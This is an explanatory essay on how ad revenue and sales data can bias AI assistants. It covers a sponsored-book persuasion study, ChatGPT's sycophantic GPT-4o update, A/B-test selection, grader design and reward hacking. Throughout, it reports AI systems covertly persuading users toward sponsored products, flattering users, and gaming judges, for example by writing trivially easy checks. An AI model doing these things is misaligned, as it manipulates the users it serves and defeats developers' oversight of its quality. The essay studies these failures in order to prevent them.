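Disclosure, the usual remedy for advertising, did little here. The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published margins of error are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat. Even a 12-point drop would leave persuasion far more effective than placement. The researchers ran the labeled condition about three weeks after the unlabeled one, which slightly weakens the comparison. They suggest that participants noticed the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued.

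Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by a nonsignificant 1.2 points in the search condition. Most people who had kept a book did not change their minds. This may mean that they had come to like what the model sold them, and that the harm was small, since the catalog came from lists of readers' favorite books. But a shop tracking its returns would also have seen little sign that the model had more than doubled how often people chose sponsored items.

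The results favor keeping sponsors' goals away from the model that gives advice, because a label doesn't undo persuasion already in the text. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such a separation, but their experiment did not test one. In the chat placement condition, the sponsored books were part of the recommendations, whereas ChatGPT puts an ad below an answer that should be free of sponsors' influence. The models also acted on instructions rather than on training with sales data. The stakes were low, since most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. People may be more careful when choosing a laptop or a loan, but a seller who matches its pitch to the right customer may do even better.

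### When the ad can talk

The separation between ads and answers in ChatGPT is already changing. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* announced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image but stay separate from the image. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* had introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an apparent early version that answered questions, recommended products and collected leads.

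This keeps the formal promise, since the model that wrote the original answer still has no sponsor. But after the click, the user may be in a similar position to participants in the labeled persuasion condition, more than half of whom chose a sponsored book. People may be warier of an agent that openly belongs to a shop than of an adviser that seems neutral but favors certain products. The book experiment can't settle this, because its participants used only one chatbot and had no independent answer to compare it with.

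OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, without specifying what they are. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will be content with ads in a labeled box and warns that ads could become part of the answer. The Center cites a January post by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, who wrote that people might soon see an ad and ask questions about it directly.

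Keeping ads separate from answers is harder when users ask about the ads. If someone asks ChatGPT whether the printer in an ad is any good, the model has to know about the ad to reply, so its answer depends on who won the auction. The company can pass the question to the sponsor's agent, but that agent is not impartial. Or it can give the ad to the main model as a claim to check against other sources. That would preserve most of the value of independence, but only if the model treats the advertiser's text with suspicion and is not rewarded for sales.

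### An economic argument for dividing the work

Economists had a theory of this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A common example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher will spend more time preparing students for the test and less time encouraging curiosity, which no test measures well.

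A shop assistant who both sells and advises shows the logic. Assume that an hour of either is equally tiring, and that the shop can measure sales but not advice. Pay is

wage = fixed amount + commission × sales

A shop assistant who earns no commission gains nothing by favoring selling or advising, and may well divide the day as the shop asks. Any commission makes an hour of selling pay more than an hour of advising for the same effort, so the assistant spends every hour selling. In practice the shift would be less extreme, but in the same direction. Raising the commission can't help, and the shop can't pay for good advice because it can't observe how good the advice is.

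Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage, even for a task it can measure well. Alternatively, it can give the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to a second worker with weak ones. Because clicks and purchases are easy to count but good advice is hard to measure, by their argument a company should reward the ad system, and not the answer model, for sales.

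The argument needs some changes to fit a language model, which doesn't get tired and can be trained on one skill without taking time from another. Baidu's ad writer, for example, improved its conversions and its compliance together. For a model, the competition is for space in the answer, which has a limited number of words and only one first recommendation. This creates a conflict only when the most useful product isn't the one that sells, as with the printers. The commission then pulls the answer away from the user's interests, just as it pulls the shop assistant away from advising.

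Random measurement errors also matter less when training a model than when paying a worker. The worker in Holmström and Milgrom's analysis dislikes uncertain income, so an employer has to pay extra to tie wages to a noisy measure. A model has no income, so a developer can reward advice more strongly than an employer could, even if the grader is imprecise, as long as its errors aren't systematic.

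The systems that write ads and answers also need separate model weights, because incentives in training act on the weights. If a company trained one set of weights to do both, the incentive to sell could affect the answers, even if each task had its own prompt and program. The separate models that OpenAI describes would avoid this, provided that neither learns from data produced to reward the other.

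The analogy is weakest for the employer, who in the theory wants both tasks done well and sets incentives accordingly. A company with an assistant can see its ad revenue every day, but the value of honest advice appears slowly, if at all, in whether people keep trusting the product. Its managers, who decide how to train both models, are therefore in the shop assistant's position. If a certain style of answer leads people to see more ads, the company profits from it even though the model that wrote the answer had no access to ad bids.

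## How can sales data still shape answers after ads are separated?

A model that has never processed a bid or a purchase can still get better at selling, because its developers know what sells. They choose which version to release and which conversations to train on, set the product's targets, and build features such as a checkout around the answers. Sales figures can influence any of these choices, even if the answer model and the ad system share no code, data or weights.

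### Choosing a version is optimization

Companies often compare several versions of a new model in an *A/B test*, which gives each version to a random group of users and measures how they respond. Releasing the highest-scoring version has much the same effect as reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor high-scoring answers. If the company compares the versions by revenue, it optimizes the assistant for revenue, even if it never used sales as a reward in training.

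Suppose a company tests eight versions, and their results on some measure follow a bell curve. The best of eight lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If persuasiveness has a correlation of 0.3 with the measure, the winner's persuasiveness exceeds the mean on average by

0.3 × 1.42 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

If the share of users who follow a recommendation varies across versions with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the release raises that share by about 0.43 points. Hardly anyone would notice that increase, but ten such releases would add 4.3 points.

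That total holds only if each new set of versions starts from the last winner and is about as persuasive on average, which might not happen if the company rebuilt every release from the same base model and data. The versions must also keep differing as much as before, and the correlation must stay at 0.3, although it could fade once the model has picked up the tactics that work. The total also depends on nothing else counteracting the drift, such as testers rejecting pushy versions. The real drift would probably be smaller, but releases come quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year.

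Revenue can make the chosen version more persuasive even when it is a minor measure. Suppose quality and revenue vary independently, persuasiveness is related only to revenue, and revenue counts a quarter as much as quality. The version with the highest combined score is about 0.10 standard deviations more persuasive than the average version. Using revenue as a veto has a larger effect. If the company rejects every version that earns less than average and picks at random from the rest, the shift is 0.24 standard deviations, more than half of what it would be if the company always released the top earner.

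Sales data can still shape answers if reviewers see it when they choose a version of the assistant, so the company has to keep revenue, clicks and purchases out of the results they review. Persuasiveness may also correlate with user ratings, so choosing versions by their ratings could still make the assistant more persuasive. The company therefore needs a separate limit on how much more persuasive a new version can be than a fixed earlier one.

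### Amazon's profit dashboard

The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019) reports a veto of this kind in product search. Its unnamed sources, some of whom worked on the project, said that Amazon's retail executives wanted the search ranking to account for *contribution profit*, which is what Amazon has left from a sale after costs such as shipping and advertising. They said the company's lawyers rejected adding profit to the ranking formula because it could cause trouble with antitrust regulators.

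According to these sources, Amazon then added profit to the dashboard that showed engineers their A/B test results. An engineer might propose a new ranking variable, test it on some shoppers for weeks, and compare profit, unit sales and a few other results with a control group. A review committee sent engineers back when a proposed variable lowered the profit score. Variables also had to improve other results, such as unit sales. One source called the variables that passed "proxies" for profit, and an outsider might not recognize them as such.

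Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It told the Journal that long-term profitability is one of several metrics it considers, and that it had made products with same-day delivery easier to find even though this hurt profit. Search Engine Land's *Report alleges Amazon manipulating search results to boost its products, profit* quotes a further statement in which Amazon called profitability "just one metric" and said it was in no way a key driver of what customers see.

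The two accounts agree that Amazon looked at profit when it tested changes, but differ on how much this mattered. Amazon's denial could be literally true even if the sources are right, because profit would have influenced which ranking criteria Amazon chose without being one of them. A company's promise that ads don't influence answers could be true in the same narrow sense even if it chose between models by how much ad revenue they brought in.

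### The update that users liked

The closest public case in an AI assistant involved user ratings instead of sales. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the problem first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in the longer report that mentions the five updates.

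OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

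Standard evaluations did not reveal the problem, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company chose to release the model because of its good results rather than hold it back over a few people's impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and it later called the release "the wrong call".

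Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected, and three employees said it had opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to OpenAI's report, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

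Adding reward signals can weaken the main one even if its weight stays the same, because training responds to differences in the total reward. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.10 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.30 higher on each of three new signals, which each have a weight of 0.15. One new signal adds 0.045 to the flattering answer's relative score and two add 0.09, so the frank answer still wins. All three add 0.135, so the flattering answer wins, and a team that tested the signals one at a time would have missed the problem.

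A small conversion reward could do the same to an accuracy reward. OpenAI has not published the weights it used or an experiment that removes the ratings signal, so any claim about how much that signal contributed relies on the company's own early assessment. Still, this is the clearest public case of a widely used assistant getting worse after its developer added a secondary signal that seemed useful.

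The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the fault. It compared versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so good results were likely whether or not the answers had improved. A company that both trained and tested its assistant on conversions would have the same problem.

OpenAI responded by committing to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. In its first report, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and in August its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed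 how it uses feedback. For a company with sales data, the most valuable of these measures is probably being able to stop a release on a tester's judgment, since a persuasive model will tend to have good metrics.

### Conversations that already contain ads

Companies also learn from logs of past conversations, and an ad can change what users ask next even when it doesn't change the answer above it. Suppose 1,000 people ask which printer to buy, and the assistant recommends the M10 to all of them. An ad for the P200 appears below 300 of the answers, and 60 of those users then ask about the P200. If the company later trains the model on these logs to anticipate follow-up questions, the model will learn to mention the P200 in its first answer, even to users who never see ads.

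The same influence can affect ratings. Someone who finds a good discount in an ad may give the answer above it a thumbs-up, and a reward model would attribute that rating to the answer's wording.

Answers also affect which ads appear. ChatGPT's ad system reads the conversation, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that Google matches ads in its AI Overviews to the text of the generated answer as well as the query. If someone asks how to keep a bedroom cool, an answer about closing the blinds gives advertisers little to match, but one about portable air conditioners can attract an ad that pays well. If revenue per conversation counted in an A/B test, versions that suggest buying something would have an advantage over those that suggest free solutions.

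A company could avoid learning from these effects by never showing ads to a small random group of users and training only on their conversations. If the group contained 5% of users, this would cost about 5% of ad revenue. Using paying subscribers' conversations instead would work less well, because subscribers probably ask different questions from free users. Deleting the ads from the logs would not be enough, since users' reactions to them would remain.

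In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers and lets users clear the data it uses for ads. These principles don't specify whether OpenAI trains on conversations in which ads appeared.

### Does a checkout affect which seller comes first?

A shopping feature can give a company a financial stake in an answer that contains no ad. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving the chat. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said that the fee did not influence product results and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference.

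According to the same announcement, when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT considers availability, price, quality, whether the merchant is the primary seller and whether it has enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said it used these factors to improve the user experience, and buying in the chat is convenient. But merchants that enabled Instant Checkout also paid a fee, so an outsider could not tell from the ranking whether convenience or the fee mattered. The Instant Checkout factor could affect who made a sale, though not which product ChatGPT recommended.

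OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (March 2026) announced that merchants could use their own checkouts because the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, no longer lists checkout among the factors for ranking merchants. It still lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller, but only as examples, so the list may be incomplete.

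The order of merchants matters because the price in ChatGPT's first response usually comes from the first merchant listed. If one shop sells the M10 for $129 and another for $125, listing the $129 shop first would make the printer look $4 more expensive. According to the help page, the first price may not be the lowest, but ChatGPT tries to highlight the cheapest offer it knows of once the user selects the product.

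OpenAI says that ChatGPT's choice of products depends on data from merchants and other third parties, OpenAI's safety standards and policies, and the responses that ChatGPT generates before it considers new search results. It says that neither ads nor partnerships influence the selection. But because of the last factor, what the model learned in training can affect which products appear. If training on sales data or logs shaped by ads had made the model favor certain brands, that preference could influence the results without any payment from those brands.

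A company can most simply remove its stake in which seller the user picks by earning the same amount from every choice. If it charges only some merchants, it should exclude from the ranking any factor that distinguishes them from the others, and publish the complete list of factors it uses.

### More visits, more ads

A company with ads also earns more when people use its assistant more often:

ad revenue = visits × ads per visit × revenue per ad

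If a new version raises visits by 5% and the other two numbers stay the same, ad revenue rises by 5%, even if the answers never mention a product.

OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. This commitment does not cover how often people return, which OpenAI says it watches because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Frequent return is often a sign of usefulness, but users were also more likely to return daily to HH, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so advertising is not the only reason to seek more daily users.

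To prevent this influence, a company would have to ignore visits when it chooses between models and instead consider whether people accomplished what they came for. OpenAI says it cares more about this than about time spent or clicks. Success is harder to measure than visits, though, because someone who doesn't come back may have solved the problem or given up.

Google's experience shows how a usage target can bypass a separation between teams. Bloomberg's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*, describes a firewall meant to keep the ads team from influencing search engineers. In February 2019, Google feared that it would miss its quarterly goal for search revenue and declared a "Code Yellow". For seven weeks, engineers from the search and Chrome browser teams investigated why searches were growing more slowly than expected.

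That month, Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote in an email headed *Re: Getting ridiculous ..* that "we are getting too close to the money". He supported aiming for more searches and users, but thought his team was getting more involved with ads than was good for the product and the company. According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), he ended the email by saying he was concerned that growth was all they were thinking about. The email became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The Star also reports the Justice Department's argument that more searches can mean more revenue.

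Other emails from the trial, described in MediaPost's *Emails Show Google Ads, Search, Chrome Execs Plotting To Boost Revenue*, show executives from ads, search and Chrome discussing how to increase searches. They also discussed launching a new mobile layout sooner to help that quarter's revenue. This evidence shows that a revenue shortfall changed the work of search engineers through a target that counted searches rather than money, but it doesn't prove that Google ranked results by how much revenue they produced.

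The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights has proposed that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising and strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align models. The Google case suggests that this separation should cover the teams' targets as well as their staff and data.

### Is trust worth more than ad revenue?

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* used a similar argument to explain why the company's assistant, Claude, has no ads. It argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would create an incentive to keep people using Claude for longer and returning more often, although the most helpful conversation may be a short one. It also argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets and product development, but accepted that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these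 problems.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in making this case. It earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it also benefits from keeping customers. But a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in no extra money by chatting more, and each answer costs money to compute. A company that sells ads can earn more from each additional conversation.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue, and that its long-term focus is on products people find valuable enough to pay for. On this view, biased answers would damage the business that the ads are meant to support. OpenAI also argues that ads let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. An economic model by Ji and colleagues gives this argument some support. In their model of a single dominant platform, ads can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise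 get none, and consumers as a whole may do best with a moderate limit on ads instead of a ban.

The trust argument is convincing for faults that users can see, such as the flattery in the model that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release. The argument is weaker for a slight bias in recommendations, because people who don't notice the bias have no reason to leave.

A company may also accept some loss of quality to earn more money. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges in its antitrust complaint against Amazon that Jeff Bezos told executives to accept more irrelevant ads in search results, because the ads brought in more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos's urging* (Ivanova, 2023) reports that Amazon called the complaint's account "grossly misleading and taken out of context".

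ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $1 billion at the end of August 2026. It reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The holiday peak may not last, but as OpenAI earns more from each visit, it would lose more revenue by withdrawing a model that people return to every day.

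## What does a judge that never sees sales data protect against?

A company that earns more when its assistant sells more can still keep sales data away from the judge, the model that grades the assistant's answers. The simplest step is to hide from the judge whether the user bought anything, because it might otherwise take a purchase as a sign of good advice. A stricter step is to keep sales records out of the judge's training as well, because a judge trained on them may favor wording that sells even when it can't see the result. Taking both steps makes the judge outcome-blind.

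Neither step changes what the company rewards the assistant for. To change that, the company has to remove sales from the assistant's own reward.

In the printer question, suppose the company earns money only from sales of the P200. An honest answer that recommends the M10 deserves 0.90 for quality, and 5% of users who see it buy the P200 anyway. A pitch for the P200 deserves 0.60, and 20% of users who see it buy the P200. An outcome-blind judge gives both answers the scores they deserve, but a judge trained on sales records gives the pitch 0.95.

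| Judge | Assistant's reward | Honest answer | Sales pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sales | Quality + 3 × conversion | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| Outcome-blind | Quality + 3 × conversion | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Trained on sales | Quality only | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Outcome-blind | Quality only | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Training favors the honest answer only in the last row. In the second row, the judge makes no mistake, but the pitch still wins because the sales term outweighs the quality score. The company can use an outcome-blind judge's scores to see how much quality it is giving up for sales. The honest answer wins with that judge whenever the weight on conversion is below 2, but it doesn't win at any weight with the judge trained on sales.

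A judge that never sees sales data can still fail to notice that an answer leaves out something important, such as the cost of ink. But if the assistant isn't rewarded for sales, training is much less likely to teach it to leave out facts that would discourage a purchase.

### The path through the user's beliefs

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams* to work out which parts of the world a trained system gains from influencing. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing affects another. For an assistant trained on quality plus conversion, two chains of arrows lead to the reward:

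answer → user's belief → purchase → reward

answer → judge's score → reward

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, there can be an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. The user's belief lies on such a chain. Hiding outcomes from the judge improves the lower chain but does not change the upper one.

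If the company removes conversion from the reward, purchases no longer directly affect the reward, so the assistant isn't rewarded for making a sale by changing what the user believes. The company also has to check for other ways the assistant could gain reward by changing users' beliefs, such as through thumbs-up ratings, which also depend on what users believe.

A company that wants to keep some credit for sales could cut the chain earlier. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Training then maximizes only the part of an action's effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate part. For the assistant, the conversion term would become

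credited conversion = chance of a purchase after this answer, if the user believed what a neutral answer would have led them to believe

Suppose a neutral answer lists the price and running cost of both printers, and 5% of users then buy the P200. 20% buy after reading the pitch, but only because it makes the printer seem cheap to run, so the pitch's credit falls to 5% and its reward to 0.75. The honest answer's reward stays at 1.05. If the honest answer included a checkout link that raised purchases to 7% without changing anyone's opinion of the printer, it would get credit for all 7%, and its reward would be 1.11.

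### What cutting the path costs

The obvious cost of such a judge is lost revenue. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points but a person is standing on it, and the long way round is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to take the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path too, much as an assistant could still help someone who arrives wanting a P200 to buy one.

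The path-specific objective also excludes sales that result from honest persuasion. For example, a user may wrongly think that a printer won't work with their phone, and correcting the mistake may lead to a sale. That sale doesn't count because it came about through a change of belief, so the quality score has to reward the correction.

The credit is also hard to calculate because nobody can observe what the same user would have believed after a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify effects that unfold over several steps, so a developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

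A simpler substitute is to reward predicted clicks or purchases. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests basing the prediction on a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions earns no extra reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that this protection depends on where the model came from. If it learned from past clicks, its predictions still reflect how people react to content that influences them. A phrase that misled last month's buyers would then raise this month's predicted sales. Taobao retrains its click predictor daily, which would let such effects keep entering the predictions.

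Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on simulated article recommenders. At regular intervals, the recommenders with the best scores replaced those with the worst. The researchers changed only this score, calculating it as if users' tastes had stayed the same or had drifted without the recommender's influence. Users' tastes then changed less during training. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. A company could score candidate versions of an assistant in a similar way.

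The simulated users' tastes still drifted because they grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to persuade could still persuade people by accident, or because it had learned to before the company changed the reward.

A sales reward can teach an assistant to steer a long conversation toward a purchase. The assistant might ask "Do you ever print photos?" because a yes makes it easier to recommend the P200 two messages later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, so later results don't affect the step's reward. In one test, a model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy checks, and MONA did not. The problem could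 return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes, which is a reason to keep sales data from an assistant's judge even if the assistant isn't directly rewarded for sales. MONA doesn't prevent an assistant from misleading a user within a single answer, and the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate.

### Taobao's shopping agent

Taobao has also trained a shopping agent on a judge's ratings of quality, without directly rewarding sales. The judge, described in *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reads a shopping conversation and two possible replies, writes a weighted rubric for that situation, scores both replies and picks the better one.

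The judge learned in three stages:

1. It imitated 4,492 worked evaluations written by a larger model, GPT-5.6-Sol.
2. Reinforcement learning on 1,503 further examples rewarded it for picking the preferred reply and, with a weight of 0.25, for supporting its claims with evidence.
3. A last round of 747 examples included 135 hard cases in which both replies met the shopper's stated requirements.

This judge was trained on conversion data, although it does not see the outcome of the answer it grades. Sun and colleagues took a month of behavior across the Taobao app and grouped it into shopping tasks that each ended in a purchase. They turned clicks and searches into a conversation and labeled the reply that fitted what the shopper did next as the better one. For the final recommendation, they paired the product the shopper had bought with another one the shopper had considered. They stored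 the purchase separately, so the judge never saw it while grading, and used it only for labels and quality checks.

These labels are better than a plain record of sales because they show which product a person chose after comparing several, but that choice may not have been good for the person. If a shopper compared the two printers and bought the P200 without thinking about ink, the label would favor recommending the P200. The team's fact checks can catch a false claim about a product, but not a poor choice. Because every task ended in a purchase, the judge can also learn little from the data about when the best advice is to buy nothing.

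Purchases mattered more in the hard cases because, when both products meet the stated requirements, the label depends on preferences inferred from the shopper's behavior, and often on which product they bought. This training stage raised the judge's accuracy on the team's benchmark by 5.09 percentage points compared with ordinary further training. The finished judge reached 82.57%, or 87.40% when it could look up product information. The experts who labeled the benchmark had also seen what each shopper did next, so the benchmark doesn't test the judge independently of sales.

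Sun and colleagues then used the judge to train a Taobao agent that handles over 100,000 queries a day. For comparison, they trained the same agent with a version of Gemini-3.8-Flash that experts had calibrated. A separate evaluation model scored the results:

| Agent's training | Expert-calibrated judge | Purchase-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.715 | 0.728 |
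| Fixed comparisons (DPO) | 0.686 | 0.705 |

The judge trained on purchases produced a larger improvement with both GRPO and DPO, but the judge that never saw sales data achieved 83% of that improvement with GRPO and 63% with DPO. A company that gave up purchase labels might therefore lose only part of the benefit. This assumes that the evaluation model is not itself biased towards what sells.

In a 14-day test on live traffic, the agent trained with the new judge raised the rate of effective shopping assistance by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33 points. The first result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), while the second was clearer (p = 0.008). Coverage of product cards, which display items to buy, rose by 7.47 points. Sun and colleagues don't report sales or returns, so we can't tell from this test whether people bought more or regretted their purchases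 less.

The agent gets no direct reward when one of its own users buys something. But if Taobao retrained the judge on shopping that the agent had influenced, the agent's successful pitches could become examples of good advice.

### Using a second judge as an alarm

Training can exploit weaknesses even in a judge that never sees sales data. A judge held out of training, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three, can reveal this exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) tracks a held-out judge over hundreds of training steps and tests a way to slow the damage.

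The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to questions outside the training set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the held-out judge, cost about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training answer.

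Two measures compare the judges. The *gap* is the training judge's score minus the held-out judge's. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge rejects. Suppose the training judge accepts seven of ten equally weighted criteria. The held-out judge rejects four of those seven but accepts one that the training judge rejected, so it accepts four in total. The overclaim fraction is 40%, and the gap is 70% − 40% = 30 points.

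In the medical run with 8 billion parameters, both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the held-out score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, because it would only make the held-out scores lower throughout. The score on the training questions stayed at about 98% late in the run, so it didn't show the decline.

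The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. For example, a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary earns credit for it only on the steps that keep the criterion about organization.

| Subject (8 billion parameters) | Criteria left out | Best held-out score | Held-out score late in training | Overclaim late in training |
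|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The best scores with and without dropout are close, so dropout helps mainly after the peak, where it slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the held-out score still fell 16.4 points from its best, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Nearly all of these results come from a single run per setting.

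Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both ask for a clear layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a whole raised the held-out score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

For a shopping assistant, some criteria, such as one against false product claims, are too important to drop at random. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting such criteria but doesn't test this. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as one about the cost of ink. A held-out judge can catch such an omission only if it has a different rubric from the training judge or is asked a more open question, such as what a careful buyer would still need to know.

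### When the alarm starts making decisions

Stopping the medical run at step 240 would have worked about as well as using dropout. But a developer could have identified step 240 as the right place to stop only from the held-out judge's scores, and using those scores to decide when to stop makes the judge part of the optimization. The same happens when a developer uses the scores to choose which version to release, as with A/B tests.

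*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) notes that selecting between systems can favor behavior that their training does not reward. When a held-out judge screens versions of an assistant, the versions that survive tend to be those whose faults the judge misses.

Suppose eight versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and the held-out judge's errors vary by the same amount, independently of quality. The version with the highest score will, on average, score about 2.0 points above the typical one. Only 1.0 of those points is a real difference in quality, and the rest is the judge's error in that version's favor. Choosing by the judge still helps, but the winning score tends to overstate the winner's quality.

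A company could restore some independence by rotating judges, choosing the version with one and evaluating it with another that had no part in the choice. If the second judge's errors are unrelated to the first's, it will rate the winner about 1.0 point above average, which is correct. The company then has to accept the result, because if it keeps trying new versions until the second judge approves one, that judge becomes part of the selection too.

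People check answers more slowly than the judge, but they make different mistakes. If they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find none misleading, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If they find 15, the rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. Asking them for an overall verdict would be a poor check, because people in the simulated shop study barely agreed on which conversations were misleading. A better check would be to have ordinary buyers read an answer and then estimate what the P200 will cost over three years. The correct figure is $199, so comparing their estimates with it directly measures whether the answer left them with a false belief.

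### Related judges share preferences

Rotation works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. In the example with eight versions, if the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second judge would rate the winner 1.8 points above average and seem to confirm most of the false gain.

One cause of shared errors is a common origin, as when the judge wrote the answers an assistant was trained on. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of each of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against each other. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that student 40%, GPT-4o's rating would be 20% above the average of the two. The *preference leakage score* for a pair of judges is the average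 of this excess for each judge rating its own student.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between judge and source of training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source is a model descended from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
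| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

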